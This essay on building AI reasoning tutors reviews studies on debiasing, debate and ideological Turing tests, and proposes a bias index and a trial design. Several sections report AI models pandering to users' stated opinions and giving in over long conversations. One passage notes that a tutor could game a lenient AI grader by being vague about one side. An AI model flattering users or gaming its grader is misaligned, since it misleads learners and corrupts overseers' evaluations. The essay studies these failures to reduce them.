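Many people would pick the agreeable version. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the extra-sycophantic one. Ordinary chatbots already flatter people a good deal, so people may like that amount and not want more. A school can require students to use a challenging tutor, but someone learning at home can switch to an ordinary chatbot.

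The experiments measured how extreme people's opinions were, whether they felt they were in the right, what they decided and whether they believed a theory. They did not measure whether people judged both sides' arguments by the same standard, which is what a fallacy course aims to teach.

### What a trial should compare

To find out whether AI tutors make one-sided reasoning worse, researchers would need to randomly assign people to an AI tutor, to the same lesson from a person or a text, or to no lesson. Everyone would judge matched arguments for both sides before and after. The table shows invented results, measured as the difference between how many of ten flawed arguments people reject on the opposing side and how many they reject on their own.

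| What is true | No lesson | Person or text | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesson is harmful however people receive it | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The lesson is harmful only when an AI gives it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The lesson is harmful and AI makes it worse | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The lesson helps, but less when an AI gives it | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If researchers compared the AI tutor only with no lesson, they could not tell the top two rows apart and might blame AI for a fault in the lesson. If they compared it only with a text, they would find the AI tutor worse in the bottom row, even though its learners had become more even-handed.

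Keeping the lesson the same across groups is hard because an AI tutor's main advantage is that it responds to each learner. Each person in the text group could read a conversation that the tutor had with someone else. They would see the same kind of explanations, but no answers to their own objections. A human tutor working by text chat could provide both the explanations and the answers.

The trial could also test whether letting learners choose what to submit makes their reasoning more one-sided. Half of the people with the AI tutor would bring their own arguments, and the other half would receive an equal number of arguments from each side. If only the people who brought their own became more one-sided, the exercises would need to change, and making the model less agreeable would not be enough.

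## Exercises that turn criticism on the learner's own side

A tutor that chooses some of the material itself can make learners question arguments they like. Psychologists and teachers have tried three ways of doing this. Learners can ask whether they would accept the same evidence if it pointed the other way, argue the opposing case, or try to state an opponent's view so well that people who hold it accept the statement as their own.

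### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases all arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. On this account, Ruth accepts the letter against Thompson because it never occurs to her to imagine the same letter about Reed. Telling her to be fair would do little, since she thinks she already is. She needs to be told specifically to imagine the letter being about Reed.

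Lord and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 150 participants. In one, students who supported or opposed capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. People usually find the study they agree with more convincing. The researchers told some students to be as objective as possible and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had found the opposite. Students told to be objective were about as biased as those given no special instructions, but those who considered the opposite judged the two studies much more evenly. In the other experiment, participants checked a first impression of someone's personality, and considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair. Both results fit the idea that "be objective" was too vague an instruction for Taber and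 Lodge's students to act on.

The exercise also reduces a quite different bias, anchoring, which is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just heard. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, argued that the number makes people think mainly of facts that fit it. They had car experts value a used car after hearing someone else's suggested price. Experts who first listed reasons why the price might be wrong were less influenced by it. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the experts presumably did not care what the car was worth.

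Later research casts doubt on part of the problem the exercise was meant to solve. An earlier version of the capital punishment experiment, from 1979, had suggested that reading mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments and found no sign that unwelcome evidence strengthens people's existing views. But people who change their minds in the right direction can still rate unwelcome studies too harshly, which is the part of the problem that matters for a fallacy course.

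Considering the opposite is the only one of the three exercises whose original test measured how people judge evidence. The test is old and fairly small, and it measured what people did straight after the instruction, so it cannot show whether they would later ask themselves the question unprompted. A learner may also have a good reason to answer "no", as Ruth does when she checks a surprising engineering report more closely than an expected one.

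### What debating does to debaters

People who have to argue for a position tend to persuade themselves of it. Teachers can use this by having students argue the side they oppose, but the same process should make students who argue their own side more sure of it.

The best evidence comes from debating competitions, which assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, then debated for about an hour. One motion was that the European Union should not have introduced freedom of movement.

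Before and after each debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely factual claims were to be true. For the motion on free movement, one claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams on each side would win most of the parallel debates on the same motion. They could win money for accurate answers.

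After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters already leaned towards the side they had been randomly assigned. The two sides differed by 7.2 percentage points in how likely they thought it was that facts that helped their case were true, and by 5.9 points in their estimates of which side would win debates other than their own. The second result matters more for fallacy lessons because debaters were judging which side had the better case.

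Hearing the other side did not remove the gap in factual beliefs. Debaters could name more opposing arguments after the debate (3.5 on average, up from 2.8), but the gap was still 5.1 points, and the fall was not statistically significant. Most of the gap remained the next day. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about the facts as less experienced ones, but they were just as biased about which side had the better case.

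These effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation and roughly a fifth of the average effect in earlier laboratory experiments. But they came from a single short debate in which debaters did not choose their side. Someone who defends the same cause for years may persuade themselves more.

Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the effect to preparation. Debaters came up with nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, and did not fully allow for this when they judged the case. A tutor could therefore have learners prepare equally for both sides before telling them which one to argue, or have them switch sides halfway. Compared with the judges, who had no side, debaters for and against the motion had moved towards their own side by about the same amount. If that held for Ruth, an hour defending Reed's position would move her about 3.5 points towards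 it, and an hour defending Thompson's would move her back. Nobody in the study argued both sides of one motion, so this is only a guess.

Encouragingly, the factual disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters fell from about 4.6 points before the debates to about 1.4 points afterwards. Many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so the debates did not reinforce their political views in the way they reinforced the assigned side. Debate practice is therefore not bad in itself, but it is risky when learners always defend what they already believe and aim to win, as many would choose to do. For example, students in Perkins's debate class learned to produce more arguments for their own side but no more for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues point out that their results may not apply where people are trying to reach agreement.

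### The ideological Turing test

In the original Turing test, a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version, the ideological Turing test, which tests whether someone can state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold them (EA Forum, *Ideological Turing test*). Caplan was replying to the economist Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberals could explain the conservative view because they listen to conservatives (Andy Matuschak, *Ideological Turing test*).

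Suppose Ruth has to write as a supporter of Thompson's plan. Thompson's real supporters will see at once that she is pretending if she writes "I don't care about birds as long as someone makes money," but they may well agree if she writes that young families are leaving because they cannot find a house. The exercise is supposed to work by making her look for the reasons that persuade her opponents, instead of the ones that are easiest to dismiss.

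In a 1972 experiment that anticipated this idea, described in a post on Econlib, Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students for and against the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical supporter and a typical opponent would endorse. Students on each side rejected more of the statements their opponents had written for them than of those their own side had written.

More recent studies have found that people do this rather well. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a study of 1,648 people, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to write 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican, regardless of their actual party. They then tested whether readers could tell who was pretending. Both parties imitated the other convincingly.

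Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people in the United Kingdom for three reasons on each side of one of three topics: veganism, COVID-19 vaccines or Brexit. Another 1,200 people then said how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 71% of these reasons passed on veganism, 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines. Many genuine reasons must also fall below their own side's average, so these rates are quite high.

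The researchers helped the writers a little by rewriting every reason in the first person and removing the insults. For example, one writer had said that people refuse vaccines because they are "idiots" who expect to become magnetic, but readers saw only a statement that the speaker expected to become magnetic.

People who passed tended to think slightly better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. People who often read about a topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass, so encountering the other side's arguments may not be enough to learn them.

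Brand and colleagues asked writers what an opponent would say and asked readers how much they agreed. They deliberately did not ask for good reasons, which is sensible for measuring whether people understand each other but limits the exercise as a lesson in reasoning. Ruth could pass by writing that nobody should listen to a man caught fishing without a permit, if enough of Thompson's supporters agreed. She would have stated her opponents' view accurately without learning whether it was a good argument. A tutor could fix this by also asking her for the strongest reason on that side, and why it is stronger than the others.

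If most people can already imitate their opponents, inability is probably not the main reason they argue one-sidedly. The exercise may help mainly by making them use knowledge they have but seldom think to use.

### Pretending in a debate

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, turned the test into a game for 203 students at the University of Michigan. Each student prepared for 25 minutes to defend either their own position or the opposing one on a topic such as abortion law. Some then debated another student by anonymous chat for 25 more minutes, while others only wrote an essay. Judges picked the better argument and guessed who was pretending. To earn the main bonus, a student had to be persuasive and pass as genuine.

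Students who argued the opposing side moved towards it by 0.91 points on a five-point scale after writing an essay and by 0.61 after debating. About two weeks later, they were still 0.73 and 0.50 points closer to it, respectively. They also felt more warmly towards people who disagreed with them. This warmth lasted until the follow-up among students who had debated but faded among those who had only written an essay.

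Gamba and colleagues conclude that debating makes the warmer feelings last, but the evidence is weak. They ran the debates first and the essays a semester or more later, shortly after the 2024 presidential election, so the two groups differed in more than the exercise. Only 13 of the students who wrote essays for the opposing side answered the follow-up. Among the debaters, those who had argued the opposing side were not significantly warmer at follow-up than those who had argued their own.

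Students who debated for their own side also did not become more extreme, and if anything moved slightly towards the other side (0.18 points). This seems to conflict with the results from debating competitions, but the researchers had recruited students with definite opinions, and people who give strong answers on one survey tend to give milder ones on the next, whatever happens in between. The incentives were different too, since the students earned nothing extra for winning an argument if the judges thought they were pretending.

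### Arguing with an AI system

An AI system can debate a learner at any hour and take whichever side the lesson needs. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested how such a conversation should work. Of the 527 US Democrats and Republicans they recruited, 469 argued with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay instead.

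The researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for either their own view or the opposing one, with a chatbot that either debated to win or looked for common ground. They also randomly chose some participants who could earn a £1 bonus for changing the chatbot's mind or showing it what it had missed. The topics included postal voting and drilling for oil and gas. Two weeks later, 350 people came back and did the same task on a new topic, such as the war in Ukraine.

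The chatbot always argued against the side the participant had to take. Participants who defended their own view therefore heard the case against it, while those who argued against their own view heard a fluent defence of what they already believed.

Zhu and colleagues found that arguing one's own side reduced polarisation more than arguing the opposing side. They had predicted the reverse, which is what had happened in classroom debates. Their main measure was the gap between how favourably people rated those who shared their view and those who did not. This gap narrowed more among people who had argued their own side (d = 0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation), and they also moved further towards the other side's position (d = 0.20).

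The table compares people who argued their own side with the chatbot to people who wrote an essay for their own side, and does the same for the opposing side. Differences are in standard deviations.

| Measured straight afterwards | Own side, with AI | Opposing side, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the gap between ratings of the two groups | 0.33 greater (just short of significance) | No significant difference |
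| Movement towards the other side's position | 0.43 greater | No significant difference |
| Understanding of the other side's perspective | 0.74 higher | 0.53 lower |

The last row suggests what went wrong. Someone who writes an essay against their own view spends the whole time on the other side's reasons, while someone who argues against it with a chatbot keeps hearing good arguments for what they already think. Zhu and colleagues think this discouraged people from reconsidering. The chatbot's counterarguments would also explain why arguing for their own side did not entrench people here, since the chatbot was probably a more persuasive opponent than most humans.

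The essay groups, 58 people split between two tasks, are too small to show how much the chatbot itself added. The true effect behind the 0.33 in the first row could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about two thirds of a standard deviation. The essay writers also worked alone, so even a larger group could not show whether an AI partner was better than a human one.

Among people who argued the opposing side, a discussion narrowed the gap between their ratings of the two groups more than a debate did (d = 0.26), and it left them understanding the other side better. Among people who argued their own side, whether they discussed or debated made no clear difference to how they felt about the two groups. The bonus did not reduce polarisation, though people who argued the opposing side reported somewhat more understanding when they could earn it. Of those told to argue the opposing side, 17.3%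 did not do so, which probably made the exercise look less effective than it was.

Two weeks later, however, those who had argued the opposing side scored higher on a questionnaire about cognitive empathy, which here means the general habit of seeing things from other people's perspectives. Their scores had not changed during the first session but rose slightly before the second (a standardised change of 0.17). Zhu and colleagues suggest that people gradually forgot the chatbot's arguments but remembered the ones they had worked out themselves.

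The result behind this appealing explanation needs to be replicated. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they looked at several periods and outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. A third of the participants had dropped out by then, and the comparison with the essay writers includes only 10 essay writers. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, which spans the whole study, neither side's empathy rose significantly.

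The benefits of arguing one's own side did not clearly last either. People shifted their opinion only on the topic they discussed, not on three others the researchers asked about. When they returned, the gap between their ratings of the two groups had widened again, although these ratings were about a new topic.

The lesson for a tutor may be to help the learner build the opposing case instead of attacking it. If Ruth is trying to defend Thompson's plan, the tutor could ask what the town would gain from it and point out reasons she has missed. She would then do the hard work of building the case without hearing her own opinions repeated back to her. The experiment's collaborative chatbot did this only in part, because it still argued for the participant's real view.

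### Why less polarised does not mean fairer

None of these studies of debate, pretending or AI dialogue gave people matched good and bad arguments for both sides. Most measured how people felt about their opponents, how well they understood them, or what they believed about the issue. All of these can improve without any change in how people judge arguments.

In the earlier example, Ruth rejected three out of ten flawed arguments for her own side and five out of ten for the opposing side. Suppose a conversation with an AI system makes her like Thompson's supporters more. She might still reject the same number of arguments from each side. Or she might go easier on their arguments out of sympathy and reject only three from each side, which closes the gap but means she misses more fallacies than before. If she changes her mind and joins Thompson's supporters, she might reject five flawed arguments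 against the plan and three for it, which is the same bias in the opposite direction.

The reverse is also possible. Ruth could learn to judge arguments fairly, rejecting eight out of ten flawed ones on both sides, and still be just as hostile to Thompson's supporters, whom she considers greedy.

Zhu and colleagues' results show that such outcomes are only loosely connected. People who argued their own side with the chatbot ended up with warmer feelings towards their opponents, but their support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay writers'. A researcher who measured only feelings would have missed that decline. However, many people had started with the highest possible score for support, so the measure of support could detect a decline more easily than an improvement.

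### A sample exchange

An AI tutor could combine the exercises by asking learners to state their test and then apply it to both sides. In this invented exchange, Ruth pastes in the letter against Reed and says it is an ad hominem. The tutor agrees and asks her to write down the question she used to decide, without naming anyone. She writes, "Would the plan be any worse if this story about its supporter were true?" The tutor then shows her the letter against Thompson and asks her to answer the same question about it.

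Ruth says that this letter is different, because hunting without a licence shows contempt for wildlife. The tutor asks, without calling her biased, "If someone said that fishing without a permit shows contempt for wildlife, would you count that against Reed's plan?" Ruth says no, because his plan would protect the wetland even if he had fished without a permit.

"Then what does the arrest change about Thompson's plan?" the tutor asks. Ruth replies that Thompson has promised to leave a strip of marsh untouched, and that someone who breaks the law might break a promise. The tutor accepts that this could matter, since part of the plan depends on Thompson keeping his promise. It asks whether the promise is in the letter, and whether any of Reed's plan depends on a promise from Reed. Ruth finds that the promise isn't in the letter, and that Reed has promised to pay for a new footpath. She decides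 that both letters fail as written and that the writers could improve them in the same way.

Next the tutor asks her for the best reason to support Thompson's plan, in words Thompson's supporters would agree with. Ruth writes that the town has no homes young families can afford. The tutor asks whether that is the reason she finds hardest to answer, and she admits it is.

Finally, the tutor gives Ruth two new letters, both sound. One points out that Thompson's budget leaves out the cost of drainage, and the other that Reed's leaves out the cost of maintaining the footpath. Ruth calls the first a good objection and the second nitpicking, because nobody can predict every cost. The tutor asks whether Thompson could say the same about the drainage, and Ruth goes back to change one of her answers.

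## Measuring one-sidedness and training tutors to reduce it

Ruth changed one of her answers at the end of that exchange, but a tutor was prompting her. A test of whether she had become more even-handed would have to come later and use new arguments, and she would have to take it without help. It would also have to be scored so that getting better at spotting fallacies could not hide a growing preference for her own side.

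### Separating skill from bias

In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for factual claims. People mark 20 statements about climate or migration and security as true or false. The correct answer suits the political left in Germany for ten statements and the right for the other ten. For example, it is true that Arctic summer sea ice covered about a third more area in 1980 than it does today, and accepting this suits the left. It is false that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year, and rejecting this suits the right.

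Stolp and colleagues calculated two scores from the answers. The first was discrimination sensitivity, the usual measure of telling true from false:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the percentage of true statements a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the percentage of false statements they accept. The function z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Changes near the ends of the scale count for more. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10. Someone who accepts true and false statements equally often has a d′ of 0.

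The bias index compares a person's accuracy on the two political kinds of statement:

b′ = z(accuracy where the correct answer suits the right) − z(accuracy where it suits the left)

Suppose two people each judge 14 of the 20 statements correctly. One correctly judges seven of the ten statements where the correct answer suits the right and seven of the ten where it suits the left, so their b′ is 0. The other correctly judges nine where the answer suits the right and five where it suits the left, so their b′ is z(90%) − z(50%), or 1.28. Both can have a d′ of 1.05, so a test of skill alone could give them the same score.

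### What the German samples showed

Stolp and colleagues gave 30 candidate statements to 446 people in July 2024, then gave the best 20 to another 1,359 people that December. They looked for statements on which people's politics predicted whether they answered correctly. This is a reasonable way to build a sensitive test, but it means the results cannot show how biased Germans are about facts in general.

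Knowledge was only weakly related to how biased people were. In the larger sample, people who knew more about current politics were slightly more biased (r = .15), and education was unrelated to bias (r = .01). People who were better at telling true statements from false ones were very slightly less biased (r = −.09). Stolp and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning, but the results fit Stanovich's view better. Kahan's version of motivated reasoning predicts that knowledgeable people will be clearly more biased, and a correlation of .15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

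An unbiased score is also hard to define. In the first sample, people judged about 76% of the security statements correctly when the correct answer suited the right, but about 52% when it suited the left. The average b′ on that topic was therefore 0.61. Germans may lean to the right on security, or the statements that suited the right may have been easier. Stolp and colleagues showed that people's politics predicted their answers even after allowing for difficulty, so differences between people's scores are informative. But a person who scores zero may not be unbiased, which makes the weak correlations with the strength of bias harder to interpret.

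The scores were also rather noisy. Stolp and colleagues split the test into two halves and checked whether people who scored high on one half also scored high on the other. After a standard correction for each half being shorter than the full test, reliability in the first sample was .65 for b′ and only .23 for d′, where 1 would mean no noise. The b′ figure is acceptable but probably slightly too high, because it comes from the same people whose answers decided which statements stayed in the test. The d′ figure is poor because the statements were deliberately difficult, so many people were close to guessing and their scores differed too little to rank them.

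A longer test would be more reliable. The formula behind the correction implies that the test would need about 43 statements to reach a reliability of .80 for b′, and nearly 270 for d′, if the new statements were like the old ones. With the current 20 statements, one person's b′ would typically be off by about 0.45. Researchers can average out such errors over a large group, but a tutor using a test like this should not tell Ruth she has become fairer just because her score moved by 0.2.

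### A bias index for fallacies

The same arithmetic works for arguments if the learner's own side replaces left and right:

b′ = z(accuracy where the right answer suits one's side) − z(accuracy where it does not)

This is an adaptation of Stolp and colleagues' index, and no published study seems to have checked how reliable it is. A positive score means the learner favours their own side, whichever side that is. The right answer depends on whether the argument is sound, as the table shows.

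| Argument | Right answer | Does that answer suit the learner's side? |
|---|---|---|
| Own-side fallacy | Flag it | No |
| Opposing-side fallacy | Flag it | Yes |
| Sound own-side argument | Accept it | Yes |
| Sound opposing-side argument | Accept it | No |

In this version, a hit is a fallacy that the learner flags and a false alarm is a sound argument that they flag.

Suppose a learner takes a test with equal numbers of fallacies and sound arguments from their own side and the opposing side. They flag 70% of opposing-side fallacies and accept 90% of sound own-side arguments, so they are 80% accurate when the right answer favors their side. They flag 40% of own-side fallacies and accept 80% of sound opposing-side arguments, so they are 60% accurate when it favors the other side. Their b′ is z(80%) − z(60%) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59.

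The next table shows, again with invented figures, how this learner might score after lessons with one of two AI tutors.

| | Before | After tutor A | After tutor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-side fallacies flagged | 40% | 45% | 70% |
| Opposing-side fallacies flagged | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Sound own-side arguments wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Sound opposing-side arguments wrongly flagged | 20% | 40% | 15% |
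| All fallacies caught | 55% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| d′ | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.70 |
| b′ | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.14 |

Tutor A has doubled the learner's bias. It has also left them no better at telling fallacies from sound arguments overall, because they now wrongly flag twice as many sound arguments from the opposing side. Tutor B has improved their judgement and removed most of the bias. A school that tested only for fallacies caught would miss most of this difference and conclude that both tutors had worked, with B slightly better.

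Neither score is enough on its own. A learner who flagged every argument would be 50% accurate on both halves of the index and have a b′ of 0, the same as a perfectly fair judge. But their d′ would also be 0, which shows that they aren't distinguishing flawed arguments from sound ones.

The conversion to z can also make bias appear to grow when the gap in percentage points has not changed. If the learner's two accuracy rates rose from 80% and 60% to 95% and 75%, the gap would still be 20 points, but b′ would rise from 0.59 to 0.97. Researchers should publish the four percentages along with the scores so readers can see which answers changed.

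### Designing the trial

The main job in preparing a trial is writing the arguments. Each needs two versions that differ only in which side they support, like the letters about Thompson's arrest and Reed's fishing. The researchers would show one version to half of the learners on each side and the other version to the rest. Each argument would then support the learner's own side as often as the opposing side, so the researchers would not mistake a difference in difficulty for bias. This avoids the problem in the German test, where the statements that suited the right may have been easier.

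No learner should see both versions in the same sitting, because the similarity would reveal the test's purpose, but the second can be used in a later test. Half of the arguments should be sound, and these should also come in matched pairs, such as the letters about the missing costs of Thompson's drainage and Reed's footpath.

Before the trial, people from both sides should read the arguments and say which ones contain a fallacy. The researchers should drop any argument the readers cannot agree on. The trial will then show little about the most contested arguments, which may be the ones where learners can most easily favour their own side.

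The researchers also need to know which side each learner is on. Stolp and colleagues' results suggest that learners should state their position on every issue in the test, rather than just the party they support. People's political values, such as concern about the climate or immigration, explained about 45% of the variation in b′, and adding their party explained only another 2%. The test should also cover several issues, because the strength of people's bias on one topic was only weakly correlated with its strength on the other (r = .10).

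The researchers would measure prior beliefs separately by asking learners, before the lesson, how likely the main factual claims are, for instance that houses on the wetland would lead to flooding. In the test, learners would assume that an argument's premises are true and judge only whether they support the conclusion. Random assignment is enough to show that a lesson changed b′, but the researchers would need the belief estimates to find out why. For example, some learners will oppose Thompson's plan but doubt that it would cause floods. If a lesson makes them harsher on arguments for the plan but not on arguments that it is safe, their wishes are a more likely cause than their beliefs.

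It would help to add another group to those that get an AI tutor, the same lesson from a person or a text, or no lesson. This group would have the same AI tutor, but with exercises that make learners apply their own test to both sides, as Ruth did with her two letters. If only the ordinary tutor widened the gap, designers would know to add these exercises.

Everyone would take the test before the lesson, right after it and about eight weeks later, always without an AI tutor to supply the opposing case. At the last test, researchers could also give them a page of readers' letters and ask for a short summary of the debate, without mentioning fallacies. Learners who had acquired the habit, and not just the skill, would criticise letters from both sides without being asked.

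The number of people a trial needs depends on the smallest change worth detecting. If learners' scores vary about as much as in the first German sample, a trial needs roughly 230 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in b′. Detecting a change as large as the one tutor A caused (0.63) would take only about 23 per group. A small trial could therefore detect a large increase in bias but could easily miss a modest one, which would matter if millions of people used the tutor.

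### Training the tutor on swapped sides

The tutor also has to judge both sides by the same standard. Companies train language models partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the models so that high-scoring replies become more likely. No published study seems to have trained a reasoning tutor to reduce its learners' one-sidedness, so the training methods described here are proposals.

The simplest approach is to reuse the matched arguments. The model would judge the letter against Thompson in one conversation and the letter against Reed in another, and score higher if its verdicts agreed. If it was 90% sure that the attack on Reed was a fallacy but only 60% sure about the attack on Thompson, it would lose marks for the difference. The scoring would also have to reward correct verdicts, on sound arguments as well as fallacies, because a model that called every letter a fallacy would be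 perfectly consistent.

AI companies already use swapped requests to test their general models. Anthropic has published assessments of political bias for its Claude models since February 2025, using pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that the law weakens healthcare. An even-handed model gives both requests equally detailed and engaged answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test also measures how well the model deals with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer.

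OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* instead scores ChatGPT's answers to realistic questions on several kinds of bias that the company had seen in its models' behaviour. It leaves out answers that rely on web search, which a tutor would need to check a claim about flooding. Axios reports that OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models.

These tests are useful but do not cover everything a tutor needs. The essay test measures how willingly a model helps each side, but a tutor also has to judge both sides fairly. A model could write equally good essays for and against the Affordable Care Act and still be quicker to notice a fallacy in one side's letters.

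Automatic grading brings its own errors. Anthropic normally uses a Claude model to grade the answers, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares that model's grades with GPT-5's on 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A tutor trained with such a grader could earn full marks by being vague about one side's arguments. Axios reports that Anthropic also accepts that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

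### Penalising unwarranted agreement

A tutor can show no bias between political parties and still agree with whoever is using it. Such a tutor would tell Ruth that the attack on Thompson was reasonable, but tell Thompson's supporters that the same attack was a disgrace. To detect this, researchers need to keep the argument the same and vary what the user seems to think of it.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured one-sidedness in 18 general-purpose models. Other models wrote 32 prompts, some sceptical and some credulous, about each of 349 factual propositions, such as the claim that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. Two AI judges rated how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the proposition by estimating how much a person who said it would pay for a bet that the proposition was true.

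The Pander Score is the slope that connects the two estimates. For each proposition, Botas and colleagues fit the line

log-odds of the answer = α + β × log-odds of the prompt

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the proposition is true, α is the support the model gives when the user seems to be at 50%, and β is the slope. They then average β over all the propositions and multiply by 100. A score of 0 means that the user's opinion makes no difference to the answer. Suppose a model's answer expresses 50% confidence when the user seems to be at 50%. If the user seems to be at 80% instead, a model with a score of 28 will express about 60% and a model with a score of 70 about 73%.

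The table gives scores for six of the companies' flagship models in August 2026. Users mostly asked questions in conversational prompts, while in instructional prompts they set a task that assumed the proposition was true.

| Model | Conversational | Instructional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
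| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models yielded more when given instructions. This is a problem for tutors because learners will often give instructions. If Ruth writes "Explain the fallacy in this letter", she assumes the letter contains one. A model that would have defended the letter in conversation may instead look for something to call a fallacy.

Going along with a request is often harmless. Botas and colleagues count it as pandering only when the truth matters, as when a doctor wrongly says a patient's symptoms are not serious and asks for a report recommending discharge. Giving someone points in favour of school uniforms to prepare for a debate does not count. The researchers also show that a model can do the task and still correct the assumption behind it. When a user asked for a sign with an exaggerated health claim, Claude Fable 5 wrote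 the sign but changed the number to one the evidence supported. A tutor could likewise explain what an ad hominem is, then add that Ruth's letter does not contain one.

The scores have some weaknesses as a guide to tutors. Botas and colleagues tested only single replies, whereas ordinary chatbots playing the tutor in LFTutor's tests often gave in over a long conversation. The size of the scores also depends on the AI judge. GPT-5.4-mini on its own gave every model an instructional score 6 to 34 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash did, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Sycophancy also varies by topic. Anthropic figures quoted by Simon Willison in May 2026 show that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both unusually high rates among the topics. A company that wants to know how its tutor handles abortion or immigration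 therefore has to test it on those subjects.

A low Pander Score can also come from stubbornness. Botas and colleagues point out that a model with rigid beliefs would do well even if it ignored good evidence, and a model that refused to help might too. They kept new evidence out of their prompts, which was right for measuring sycophancy but means their test can't detect whether a model ignores good evidence.

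To fix this, training would use two kinds of conversation. In the first, the learner repeats an opinion or gets annoyed without adding a reason, and the tutor loses marks if it changes its verdict. In the second, the learner makes a good point, and the tutor loses marks if it keeps its verdict. An example of the second is the learner who said that defence spending was a major cause of victory in the Cold War, not the only one. Without the second kind of conversation, penalising agreement would produce a tutor that treats every objection as another mistake.

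### When one side argues worse

A tutor that holds both sides to the same standard may still criticise one side more often. Suppose that in Ruth's newspaper, five of the 20 letters for Thompson's plan contain a fallacy, and ten of the 20 against it do. A fair tutor would flag all 15. A tutor trained to criticise both sides equally often would have to overlook five fallacies on Ruth's side or invent five on Thompson's. This false balance would be particularly bad for Ruth, who would never learn that her own side was arguing worse.

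Both versions of each matched letter contain the same fault by design, so the tutor should give them the same verdict. With arguments taken from real life, one may be better than the other, so the tutor should earn marks only for accuracy.

"Smoking causes cancer, so the council should discourage it" and "smoking does not cause cancer, so the council should leave it alone" have the same form, but only the first has a true premise. Training a tutor to treat them alike would teach it to ignore facts. Training pairs should therefore swap something that does not affect the strength of the argument, such as whose plan a personal attack is about, or come with an instruction to assume that the premises are true.

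Reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a swap is fair. In the invented exchange, Ruth said Thompson's arrest mattered because her plan depended on a promise. If Reed had promised nothing, the letters would not have been a true pair, and training should reward rather than penalize a tutor that noticed this. Reviewers from both sides could catch some of these cases before training, though probably not all.

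OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, now addresses part of the problem. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) presents the revision as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It should not assume that someone wants a slanted answer because of what they seem to want to hear.

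That would serve a tutor well. If Ruth sounds angry about Thompson, the model should not take this as a request to help her attack him. But objectivity is only a default, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the model can take a side when asked. Learners can therefore turn off this objectivity in an ordinary chatbot. A tutor's developer can limit what learners may ask for, but will still want the tutor to take a side in some exercises, such as helping Ruth build the case for Thompson's plan. One suggestion in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that a model should say when it is being persuasive, which a tutor could easily do.

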